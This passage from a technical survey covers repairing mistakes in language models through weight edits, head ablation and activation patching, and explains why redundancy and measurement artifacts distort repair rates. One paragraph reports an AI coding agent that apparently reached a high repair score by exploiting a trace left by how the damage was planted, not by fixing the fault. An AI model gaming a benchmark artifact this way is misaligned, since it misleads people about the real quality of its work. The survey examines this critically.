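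Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in the same model. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in their experiment, compared with 166-fold here, probably because they deleted both weights.

To repair the damage, the independent researcher froze the whole model and trained one new vector, which was added to the damaged row. The training lasted 400 steps and rewarded the model for matching the undamaged model's logits. Perplexity fell to 25.2. The researcher measured recovery by the average log loss, the logarithm of perplexity:

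recovery = (7.97 − 3.23) / (7.97 − 2.86) = 93%

In terms of perplexity, the repaired model was still about 45% worse than the original.

Training could have restored the missing weight, but it spread the change over dozens of entries instead. Keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model much worse again. The new vector was nearly three times as long as the original row, and its cosine similarity to that row was only about 0.13. The finished row also contains the weights that survived the deletion, so it may resemble the original somewhat more than that figure suggests.

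A row with very different weights can produce the same output because each row gives just one number, the weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs on one token are 10, 5 and 5, rows with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both give 10, even though their cosine similarity is zero. If the inputs on another token are 10, 0 and 0, the first row gives 10 and the second gives 0. A repair can therefore match the original on the test text and behave differently on other text. The 93% comes from one sample of Wikipedia text, so it doesn't rule this out.

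The entire repair lies in the original row and affects the rest of the model through the same single number, although the researcher calls it a distributed circuit. The repair replaces the deleted weight without moving its function to another part of the network.

Subramanian and colleagues also found that an important weight is not necessarily a good one to train. When they trained only the largest weights of an undamaged OLMo-1B, its accuracy on school science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing. A small update spread across the MLP output matrices instead raised accuracy to 69%.

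### Editing weights and switching parts off

Whether ablation could replace these edits depends on the kind of damage. Noise adds a harmful signal, so ablating the part that produces it may help. Deleting a weight removes a signal, which ablating another module can't restore. The experimenter then has to supply the missing signal by editing weights or patching in an output from an undamaged model.

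Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, studied bit flips, hardware faults that can make a single weight very wrong. To find the damaged layer without an undamaged copy of the model, they scaled each layer's contribution up and down by 10% to 40% and looked for the layer where this changed the loss unusually strongly. They repaired one damaged model by switching off that layer's attention and MLP together, a larger unit than a single module, without editing any weights.

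Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the damage. The remaining 10-point gap may come from losing the layer's healthy weights along with the corrupted one. The one-matrix repair by Fan and colleagues kept the healthy weights and came within 3.5 points of the original score, though on a different model and test.

### Why planted damage is easier to repair

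Fan and colleagues used planted damage partly because it guarantees that a fix exists. With a natural mistake, by contrast, a repair may fail either because the attempt was poor or because no small change to the weights can correct the mistake.

Deliberate damage is also added after training, when the other modules already work and have had no chance to adapt to it. Once the fault is removed or made small enough, those modules can work as they did before. Random noise in eight rows also has no near-copy elsewhere that would keep causing the failure. A learned mistake, by contrast, develops together with the rest of the network and may depend on several modules, as the sign errors seem to.

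Experimenters also choose damage that makes a clear test. Fan and colleagues tried three noise strengths. The two weaker ones barely affected accuracy, and they used the strongest, which broke the model. Noise that strong made the fault easy to find, since the corrupted matrix stood out in a simple comparison of weights.

Aluguvelly found that the damage had also left a less obvious trace, one that a real failure might not leave. The models' original weights had 16-bit precision but were stored in a 32-bit format, so the last 16 bits of every healthy weight were zero. Calculating the damage at 32-bit precision made those bits nonzero in many of the damaged weights. An AI coding agent used this trace to raise the accuracy of one model, SmolVLM-256M, from 38.5% to 83.9%, about the undamaged level. When Aluguvelly rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, the model gave the same wrong answers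 as before, but the agent's repairs left accuracy at 38.8%, so most of its earlier success had depended on the trace.

The repair tools may suit the planted faults too, as Bolla and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiments. They therefore tried similar edits on failures caused by bad training. They fine-tuned four of their models on unrelated text, with too high a learning rate, or on examples with flipped labels, and measured mean accuracy on the adjective task:

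| Cause of failure | Before repair | After weight edits | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 34.9% | 35.5% | 74.6% |
| Learning rate too high | 60.2% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Flipped labels | 50.8% | 50.8% | 71.9% |

The edits gained at most 0.6 points. Further training with LoRA on 32 correct examples raised accuracy to at least the original models' mean of 71.9%, though some of that gain probably came from learning the task better than the original models had.

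## Why correlated modules in one layer lower the repair rate

Several modules can each cause the same learned mistake. If they are active on the same prompts, removing one usually leaves another that still causes it. A small invented model shows how much this lowers the repair rate, and under what conditions.

### Two modules that push the same wrong answer

Suppose modules A and B can each push a model towards a wrong answer. On any prompt, each module is equally likely to be inactive, with a push of 0, or active, with a push of 2. The model answers wrongly if the two pushes add up to more than 1, so one active module is enough to cause an error. The correlation ρ between the pushes is 0 if the modules are independent and 1 if they are always active on the same prompts.

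1. Count an active module as 1 and an inactive one as 0. Each has a variance of 1/4, and their covariance is P(both active) − 1/4. So ρ = (P(both active) − 1/4) / (1/4), which gives P(both active) = (1 + ρ)/4.
2. Module A is active half the time, so it is active alone with probability 1/2 − (1 + ρ)/4 = (1 − ρ)/4. The same holds for B, so exactly one module is active with probability (1 − ρ)/2.
3. An error occurs when one or both are active, which has probability (1 − ρ)/2 + (1 + ρ)/4 = (3 − ρ)/4.
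4. If one module is active, removing it takes the sum from 2 to 0 and repairs the error. If both are active, removing either leaves a sum of 2, and the answer stays wrong.
5. The share of errors that one removal can repair is therefore

repair rate = [(1 − ρ)/2] / [(3 − ρ)/4] = 2(1 − ρ)/(3 − ρ)

This repair rate assumes that the best module to remove is chosen for each failure. Always removing module A repairs half as many failures. The table applies the formulas to 1,000 prompts.

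| ρ | One active | Both active | Errors | Repaired by the best module | Repaired by always removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 250 | 750 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 375 | 625 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 450 | 550 | 18% | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% | 0% |

Correlation makes errors rarer here, because the pushes bunch together on fewer prompts, but it makes the remaining errors harder to repair.

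Extra copies lower the repair rate even without correlation. With three independent modules of this kind, removing one repairs 3/7 of the errors (43%), and with four it repairs 4/15 (27%). Correlation accounts for more of the drop when each module is rarely active. If two independent modules are each active on only 10% of prompts, they are rarely active together, and removing one repairs 95% of errors. If their activity is correlated at ρ = 0.5, the rate falls to 62%.

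The lower repair rate also depends on one module's push being enough to cause an error. If the answer were wrong only when the sum exceeded 3, every error would require both modules, and removing either module would repair every error at any value of ρ. Correlation would then only make errors more common.

The arithmetic holds for any two modules, but it describes two heads in one layer particularly well. Removing one head cannot change the other's output, so the second head's push stays at 2. If the modules were in different layers, the later one might weaken or strengthen when the earlier one is removed. Heads in one layer also share an input, so a misleading signal from earlier layers reaches all of them, which is a reason to expect correlated pushes, although each head may read a different part of the input. The arithmetic leaves out any compensation by later layers, which could make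 repair even harder.

### Repairs that succeed on the same failures

Correlation can also exist between the outcomes of repairs, meaning that removing different modules tends to correct the same failures. This affects a search through many modules. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and removing any one of them repairs 5% of failures. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one head works on a given failure is

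1 − 0.95³² = 81%

If all 32 heads succeed and fail together, the chance is 5%, because trying a second head adds nothing.

The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. Each failure gets its own repair probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and every head then succeeds or fails independently with that probability. Some failures are easy for nearly any head and most are hard for all of them. The mean repair probability is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two heads' outcomes is 1/(a + b + 1). A mean of 5% and a correlation of 0.3 require a = 0.117 and b = 2.217. The chance that all 32 heads fail is then

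(b/(a + b)) × ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) × … × ((b + 31)/(a + b + 31)) = 0.71

which leaves about 29% of failures with at least one working head.

| Correlation between outcomes | Failures with at least one working head | Average number of working heads on those failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 8.6 |
| 1 | 5% | 32 |

The all-pairs rate and the rate for any fixed head are both 5% in every row; only the best-module rate changes. In an experiment, this kind of correlation would show up as most failures having no head that repairs them, while a few have five or six.

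The repair rate also depends on which heads the experimenter tries. If heads in one layer always repaired the same failures and heads in different layers were independent, trying all 32 heads of one layer would repair 5% of failures, while trying one head in each of 32 layers would repair 81%.

Two modules' pushes can be positively correlated even when their outcomes, meaning whether removing each module repairs an error, are negatively correlated. In the two-module model with independent pushes, removing A repairs a third of the errors and removing B repairs a different third, so the outcomes have a correlation of −0.5. Raising the correlation between the pushes to 0.8 raises the correlation between the outcomes only to −0.1.

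Outcomes can also be positively correlated for other reasons. Some failures have such a small margin that removing almost any module corrects them, and others depend on a chain of modules, so removing any one module in the chain corrects them. The long action-tracking puzzles studied by Li and colleagues look like the second case, since zeroing any one of four heads raised the right token's average probability by about 0.6. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so any two of those heads must have helped on some of the same errors. Li and colleagues also found single heads whose removal helped in three other models, though they measured probabilities rather than corrected answers.

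### Why a patch can succeed where an ablation fails

Both calculations so far concern ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching measures a different quantity. The proof assumes that the margin is a fixed base plus the contributions of several modules, which Khemais calls carriers:

- Patching a module changes the margin by its contrast, which is its contribution on the correct input minus its contribution on the failing one.
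- Ablating it to zero changes the margin by minus its level, where the level is its contribution on the failing input alone.

Suppose the base is 0.5 and three carriers each contribute −0.5 on the failing input and 1.5 on the correct one. The contrast is 2.0 and the level is −0.5.

| Change to the failing run | Calculation | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −1.0 | wrong |
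| One carrier patched | 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | +1.0 | right |
| One carrier ablated | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −0.5 | wrong |
| Two carriers ablated | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 | tie |
| All three ablated | 0.5 | +0.5 | right |

Patching any one carrier repairs the answer, so the single-module repair rate is 100%, but ablating any one repairs nothing. Khemais's example uses 1 instead of 1.5 and gives the same result.

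The patch adds 2.0 to the margin, of which 1.5 comes from new support for the right answer and only 0.5 from cancelling the carrier's support for the wrong one. A successful patch is therefore poor evidence that the patched module caused the failure.

Conversely, a module that contributes −1.5 on both inputs has a contrast of zero, so patching it does nothing, but ablating it adds 1.5 to the margin. Mean ablation, which inserts an average, lies between the two methods.

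Khemais tested the distinction in tiny transformers trained to look up a value in a short list of pairs. A marker indicated whether the query showed the real key or a stand-in. In one network, patching a single MLP block between the two kinds of query flipped the answer 85% of the time. Ablating the same block left 57% of answers correct on the kind of query that had received the patch. These results confirm that patching and ablation can disagree, but they don't measure how often either method repairs a real mistake, because the interventions turned correct answers into wrong ones.

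### A head and the MLP block of its own layer

The additive model treats every module's contribution as fixed, which is false for a head and the MLP block of the same layer, since the block usually reads what the heads have written. Let r be the stream that the block reads, h the output of the removed head, and g the normalisation step followed by the MLP. Removing the head then also changes the MLP's output by

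g(r − h) − g(r)

Khemais shows that for small h this change is roughly proportional to the head's output, with an error that grows at most with the square of its size. Removing only the MLP block involves no such term, because the heads run before it. The term also vanishes in models like Pythia, where the heads and the MLP block run in parallel.

The extra term can determine whether a repair works. Suppose the margin is −1.0 and a head contributes −1.2, so removing the head would give +0.2 if nothing else changed. If the MLP block was adding +0.5 to counteract the head, removing the head also removes that +0.5, so the margin ends at −0.3 and the repair fails. If the block was instead passing on the head's signal and adding another −0.5, that disappears too, so the margin ends at +0.7 and the repair works.

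In one of Khemais's trained networks, removing one head made the network misread 93% of the queries that showed the real key, while it still answered 96% of the stand-in queries correctly. Also removing the MLP block of the same layer repaired this failure but caused another. The network then answered 99.7% of the real-key queries correctly but misread 98% of the stand-in queries.

Across 39 combinations of removed modules in five such networks, the additive model predicted the answers less well when the interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). Khemais withdrew an early claim that there was a clear cutoff between good and bad predictions, because the cutoff seen in 14 of these combinations failed on the other 25. A large interaction is therefore a reason to doubt a sum of single effects, but these results give no threshold for trusting one.

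### Interactions among GPT-2's heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in a real language model, GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task. They patched each head's output from the normal prompt into a run with three unrelated names, and then from that run into the normal one.

If the margin were a simple sum, the first patch would raise it by the head's contrast and the second would lower it by the same amount. For head 9.9, a name mover, the first patch raised the margin by 2.58, but the second lowered it by only 0.29. The difference of −2.28 is the interaction between the head and everything that carries information around it, including the other heads in layer 9.

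The gap between the two patches arises only when contributions do not simply add up, so its cause differs from that of the gap Khemais describes between patching and zero ablation, which can arise even when they do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that their interaction is zero whenever the later layers respond linearly to the changes, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. When the second prompt swapped the two names instead of introducing three new ones, the two patches ranked GPT-2 small's heads in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the new names).

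The researchers also measured interactions between heads, again defined as the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. A positive value means each head matters more once the other is removed.

Some of the backup heads contributed more once the name movers were removed. Removing head 10.2, for example, lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, which copy names much as the name movers do, contributed about the same whether or not the name movers were present, with interactions of at most 0.02.

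Those three heads behave like module B in the two-module example, where the pushes are also additive. A repair scored yes or no can fail because of a parallel module even when the interaction measured in logits is zero. An experimenter who searched only for positive interactions would miss this kind of redundancy. However, Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads as a group do interact with the name movers.

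Heads that work in a chain had negative interactions, meaning that each head mattered less once the other was gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in all 36 pairs they tested, where one head detects or traces the repeated name and the other steers attention away from it. The second removal mattered less because the first had already broken the chain and done part of the damage.

Ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The heads outside the circuit supported the right name while the circuit was intact, but pushed towards the wrong one once it was ablated. If repairing a mistake requires ablating several heads together, ablating a larger set may therefore work less well than ablating a smaller one.

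### Evidence of redundancy within a layer

Similar heads are the most obvious place to look for redundancy. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) measures how similar each head is to the others in its layer, and reports that heads in the middle layers were more distinct than those in the early and late layers. If similar heads promote the same answers, single-head repair should be harder in the late layers, where Agarwal and colleagues found that most sign errors form. The similarity scores can't confirm this, because they don't compare which answers the heads promote on failing prompts.

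*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports very similar heads in a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. Three heads in one layer had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.95, and two heads in the layer before had a similarity of 0.92. But these figures compare the heads' average outputs, and two heads with nearly parallel averages can still vary independently from one input to the next, in which case ρ would be zero.

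The paper also ablates pairs of heads and treats joint damage smaller than the sum of the individual effects as a sign of redundancy. But if two heads can substitute for each other, we would expect the joint damage to exceed that sum, as it did for GPT-2's name movers and their backups. A smaller joint effect is more typical of heads that act in sequence, or of damage that has reached a ceiling.

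#### Shared keys and values

The architecture of current models gives another reason to expect correlation. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies a weighted mix of those tokens' values. In grouped-query attention, several heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer in eight groups of four, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 in four groups of seven.

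For one head, the output is

output = O × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

where each v is a token's value, each w is the head's attention to that token, and O is the head's own output matrix. Heads in a group use the same values but have their own queries and output matrices. If two of them attend to the same misleading token, they copy the same misleading information, and removing one head leaves the other's copy in place. They may also attend to different tokens, or turn the same value into pushes towards different answers.

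It is still unclear how much sharing raises the correlation in practice. Sandoval reports that any eight even-numbered heads repaired the error and that odd-numbered heads never did. This pattern does not fit the expectation, because it splits every group in half.

#### Removing several heads of one layer

A more direct test is to remove increasing numbers of heads from one layer. If the heads can substitute for one another, removing some should have little effect, but removing all of them should have a large one.

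Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, ran this test on a ten-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. They trained it to continue number sequences, then replaced some of the numbers with zeros and checked whether it still predicted the right next number. They use "repair" to mean the model's own recovery from a damaged prompt, not a correction by an experimenter. They disabled heads by making them attend equally to all earlier tokens, so each disabled head still output an average of what it read.

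| Numbers replaced | No heads disabled | 4 of 8 disabled | 6 of 8 disabled | All 8 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The figures are accuracies averaged over the ten layers. Disabling all eight heads of a layer made almost no difference. Either other layers must have made up for the loss, or the model could do without any one layer's attention pattern. The heads within a layer couldn't have substituted for each other, because all of them were disabled. The average is unlikely to hide a single vital layer. If disabling one layer's heads had cut accuracy to zero and disabling those of any other layer had left it unchanged, the average in the top row would have been about 85%.

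Removing the most suspicious head in layer 77 of Qwen-2.5-72B corrected none of the model's sign errors, and neither did removing all of the layer's attention, which supports the same conclusion. A low single-head repair rate is therefore evidence of redundancy within a layer only if removing the layer's heads together repairs the mistake. In the sycophancy result, a layer-18 MLP block seemed to matter when tested whole but not when tested slice by slice, which would meet this condition if the two interventions had been comparable.

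### The nearest thing to a direct count

No published study seems to have measured both single-module repair rates and the correlation between modules of the same layer in one experiment. The evidence for a link between them comes from the calculations above and from separate cases that each cover only part of it.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, come close to counting how often one head is enough. They studied models that answer questions about pictures. A model shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are should answer from memory, not from the picture. In cases where the model answered correctly, the researchers zeroed the heads that supported the answer from memory.

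Zeroing the whole group of supporting heads switched the answer to the colour in the picture in 68% of cases for Qwen-VL 7B and 96% for PaliGemma 3B. Among those cases, a single head was enough to switch the answer in 14.5% for Qwen-VL and 64.7% for PaliGemma. Qwen-VL, which was harder to switch with one head, also had the larger group, with 21 heads compared with 8 in PaliGemma.

This is a best-module rate, which few studies report, and it varies more than fourfold between two models on the same task. But it counts correct answers that the experimenters broke. The heads also came from the second half of each network, not from a single layer, so the result shows redundancy within a group of heads but not whether that redundancy lies within one layer.

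In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) tested every head of a small model, Laya, on a real mistake. Laya has 28 layers of 16 heads and chooses between options without generating text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model should choose by the description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned chose by the name in 66.9% of a sample of 320 questions.

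Each of the 448 heads was ablated in turn by replacing its output with its average. With the most effective ablation, seven fewer of the 80 answers followed the name, a drop of 8.8 percentage points. That drop is probably inflated because it is the largest of 448 results on a small sample. On 160 questions of other kinds, ablating the head with the largest effect on the option scores lowered the share of answers that followed the name from 75.0% to 70.6%, a net change in about 6% of the mistaken answers. Ablating a random head lowered it to 74.5% on average.

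Larger interventions show how the mistake is spread out:

| Intervention | Answers that followed the name | Accuracy with names in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| All 16 heads of layer 12 ablated | 54.7% | 85.0% |
| Reading of names blocked in layer 16 | 25.7% | not reported |
| Reading of names blocked in layers 14 to 17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |

Layer 12 was the most effective layer to ablate, but removing all its heads still left most of the mistakes. The model scores each option at a marker token, and in another test the researchers blocked only that marker's attention to the option's name. Doing this in all 16 heads of layer 16 removed about 62% of the mistaken answers. Ablating those heads entirely lowered the share of mistaken answers by less than 5 points, probably because some of them also help the model follow the description. Layer 16 had some of the largest effects in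 both directions.

The contrast within layer 16 is the best available example of a mistake that depends on one layer but not on any single head in it. It doesn't show that the heads substitute for each other. Sixteen heads with effects of up to 8.8 points each could add up to far more than the 41 points that blocking achieved, so many small contributions would explain the result equally well. Blocking four layers also did more than blocking any one, so neighbouring layers carried the same signal.

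Khan and colleagues report the average effect of removing each head, which gives the repair rate for a fixed head but not for the best head on each question. Recording which of the 448 removals in their sweep corrected each answer would give the best-head rate and show whether heads in the same layer correct the same answers more often than heads in different layers do. Measuring each head's push towards the name on every question would show how correlated those pushes are, and removing pairs of heads would show which heads can substitute for each other.

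## What can distort a measured repair rate

Even a complete record of which heads repair which failures would be misleading if the ablation removed the wrong thing, or if some failures would have disappeared without intervention. Several studies, most from 2026, indicate how large these errors can be.

### The value that replaces the module

Zero, mean and optimal ablation can each make a different head look most important. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that changes the model's output least on average. Suppose a model has three heads and sees two kinds of prompt equally often. Heads A and B add their output directly to the margin, while a later module adds the absolute value of head C's output. The last three columns give the average absolute change in the margin.

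| Head | Output on prompt type 1 | Output on prompt type 2 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Zero ablation ranks head A first, mean ablation ranks head C first, and optimal ablation ranks head B first. Head A has the same output on every prompt, so only zero ablation disturbs it. Head C's average output is 0, a value it never produces, and inserting that average lowers the margin by 1.5, while inserting 1.5 instead has no effect. Only head B carries information about the prompt that the model uses.

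Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can do damage either by deleting information about the prompt or by "spoofing" later modules, which means passing them a value that suggests a different prompt or that they have never received. Optimal ablation keeps the deletion and minimises the spoofing. On GPT-2 small's name-completion task, Li and Janson measured how far ablating each head or MLP block moved the model's predictions. For the median module, optimal ablation had 33% of the effect of mean ablation and 11% of the effect of zero ablation. By definition, optimal ablation can't have a larger effect than the other two, but most of zero ablation's effect evidently came from spoofing.

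The ablation methods also ranked the modules differently. For a reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each module's output with the one it produced for the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Optimal ablation replaces a module's output with the constant that best preserves the model's existing behaviour, including its mistakes, so it probably understates how often removing a module fixes them. Choosing the constant that gives the most correct answers would amount to training a small correction, and its success would not show that the module had caused the mistakes.

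An independent researcher found that zeroing attention heads and mean-ablating them gave conflicting results in Gemma-2-2B for a feature that becomes active when a word repeats. Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head was responsible, but mean ablation of the same head raised the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% rise from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed.

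Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on grade-school mathematics by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. But those heads were found using zero ablation, and a search using mean ablation might have found different ones.

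The gap between patching and ablation can be larger still because they measure different quantities. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied "caving", in which a model gives up a right answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In OLMo-2-7B, patching one head, 18.19, with its output from the prompt without the hint restored the right answer in 53% of cases. Mean ablation of the same head lowered the caving rate only from 58% to 48%, preventing about a sixth of the failures.

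### Whether the code removes the intended head

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers per token. The attention block joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers in the list belong to head 0 only before the multiplication, because the matrix mixes the outputs of all 12 heads.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing research code and found that it zeroed the outputs of the matrix that combines the heads. Suppose a block has two heads that produce 3 and 1, and the matrix returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head means zeroing its number before it enters the matrix, which gives 1 and −1. Removing the second head the same way gives 3 and 3. Zeroing the matrix's first output gives 0 and 2, which removes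 neither head.

Huang ran the faulty and corrected code on a task in which GPT-2 small had to finish repeating a sequence of four words. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code still changed the model's output, so the error was easy to miss.

A common safeguard, described in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), is to check that the intervention code leaves the logits exactly the same when installed but inactive. The faulty GPT-2 code would pass this check because it does nothing while inactive. Huang's tests are better suited to the problem because they confirm that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's numbers before the output matrix and leaves every other head's numbers unchanged. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches heads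 before the output matrix, which also avoids changing the keys and values that several heads share.

Correct code can still remove less than the researcher intended. Some experiments delete one direction from the model's activations, often the one a probe (a simple classifier) uses to read some quantity. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this and then trained a new probe on what remained. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the new probe was as accurate as the old one. If an activation holds the same value twice, as (y, y), another probe or the model can still read the second copy after the first is deleted.

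Jiang then deleted directions one after another until no simple probe could read the quantity. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions instead. If a mistake persists after a researcher deletes one direction, it may therefore still depend on the information the researcher meant to remove.

### Scores that cannot move

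GPT-2 small solved none of Huang's addition problems, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, and at that level removing a module can make the model much less confident without changing many answers. The log-probability of the right answer could still change on both tasks.

A repair experiment uses only cases the model got wrong, so accuracy starts at zero. Any change in accuracy must therefore be an improvement, even if the intervention only disturbs the model at random.

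The limit on answer length can also distort a score. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) trained a small correction for Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model, to help it solve mathematics problems with misspelt text. With a limit of 100 tokens per solution, the correction seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. With 512 tokens, the corrected model scored 3.5 points below the original. The 100-token test had counted unfinished solutions as empty, which favoured versions of the model that wrote less.

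### Failures that disappear on their own

If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples, rerunning its failures on that question appears to repair 60% of them, even though the model hasn't changed. If a failure counts as repaired when at least one of three reruns is correct, the rate rises to about 94% (1 − 0.4³).

The experimenter has to measure this baseline by rerunning the unchanged model on the questions it failed, because overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Suppose a model always gets the same half of its questions right and gets each of the others right 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 60%, but all its failures come from the harder half, so one rerun corrects only 20% of them on average.

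Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, did so with 536 failures by teams of AI agents on web tasks. Each of three methods had up to three attempts:

| Method | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Untouched rerun | 6.90% |
| Agents look for mistakes in their failed answer | 4.29% |
| Separate critic reviews the failed answer | 3.73% |

The table shows no sign that the criticism helped, but without the first row the critic would appear to have repaired 20 failures. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 earlier successes three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. They had set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its top-scoring token, but small numerical differences or a changed web page can still alter the course of a long task.

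A real repair should succeed more often than an intervention at a random location. In one study of agents, a single intervention at a step that showed symptoms of the failure repaired 20.15% of failures, while intervening at a random step repaired 3.73%. These interventions changed the agents' instructions, not modules, but the same comparison would work for an ablation.

Reruns matter less when the experimenter feeds in a fixed text and measures the margin, since the same calculation should give the same result. Even then, the failure may disappear on replay. Agarwal and colleagues found that this happened with nearly half of Gemma's determinant errors.

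*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) offers a fairer design for long tasks. It replays a model's recorded game up to a chosen point, then samples ten continuations with a fix and ten without, all with the same token budget. Samples this small can reveal only large effects. If the model succeeded 7 times with the fix and 4 times without, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time even if the fix had no effect.

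### Random modules and side effects

Removing an arbitrary module may also change behaviour, and rerunning the unmodified model does not measure that effect. Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared the best head with a random one in five models, mean-ablating 40 to 50 heads one at a time in each. In four of the models, removing the best head lowered caving by at most 1 percentage point more than removing a random one. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, where removing the best head lowered caving from 58% to 48%. But the same ablation lowered accuracy on questions without a hint from 100% to 83%, so it might do more harm than good as a general fix.

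Huang compared the five heads that mattered most to copying with 1,000 random sets of five heads and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected five. Matching by layer matters because four of the five were in the first two layers. On new prompts, removing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. No control set had an average drop as large as that of the selected heads. Huang removed one head at a time, so these averages do not show what removing five heads together would do.

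Removing one of the selected heads also affected addition, lowering the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying. About 8% of random sets showed as large a difference between the two tasks, and about 27% did in a larger rerun. The heads clearly affect the model's output, but they may not be specific to copying.

### The best of hundreds

Picking the best head and measuring its repair rate on the same failures can inflate that rate. Suppose that removing any one of a model's 784 heads corrects 5% of failures by luck, and a researcher tries every head on the same 40 failures. Each head repairs 2 of them on average. If repairs are independent across heads, there is a 93% chance that the best head repairs at least 7, or 17.5%. On new failures, its expected rate would still be 5%.

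Real effects also shrink when measured on new data, though less than chance ones do. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found a set of seven heads in Gemma-2-2b whose patching reversed 89% of caved answers on the data used to select the heads and 80% on new data. Of 30 random sets of seven heads, the best reversed 29% on the selection data and the average was 4%, so the selected heads did far better than chance even on new data.

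*ObserverBench* (2026) separates the stages more strictly. It ranked 784 heads by where they attended, ablated only the top 32 on a separate batch of prompts, and kept eight. It then tested those eight on 256 further prompts, against control heads from the same layer that shared the same keys and values. The selected heads lowered the margin much more than the controls did.

An inflated repair rate can stay high on a separate test batch if that batch repeats prompts from the selection data. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses separate batches for selection and evaluation, but some test settings repeat the same inputs. In the caving study, a question from the selection data could reappear in the test data with a different kind of hint.

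Random modules are too weak a control for a module found by search, because the researcher chooses the best module from the search but doesn't select among the random ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a control that repeats the whole search with random activations in place of real ones, ranks the heads by their accidental success, and patches the top ones together. This control has as many chances to succeed by luck as the real search had.

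### Prompts that come in groups

Confidence intervals usually assume that every failure is a separate piece of evidence. Failures built from one template, or sampled from one prompt, tend to succeed or fail together. With m failures per group and a correlation of r between their outcomes, the effective number of failures is roughly

total failures / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 100 failures fall into 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are equivalent to 100/3, or about 33, independent failures. A repair rate of 50% then has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points instead of 10.

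Researchers can allow for this with a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole groups at random, with replacement, until they have as many groups as in the original data, and recalculate the repair rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If the study also searched for the best module, each repetition should include the search, because otherwise the interval describes only the module selected in the original search.

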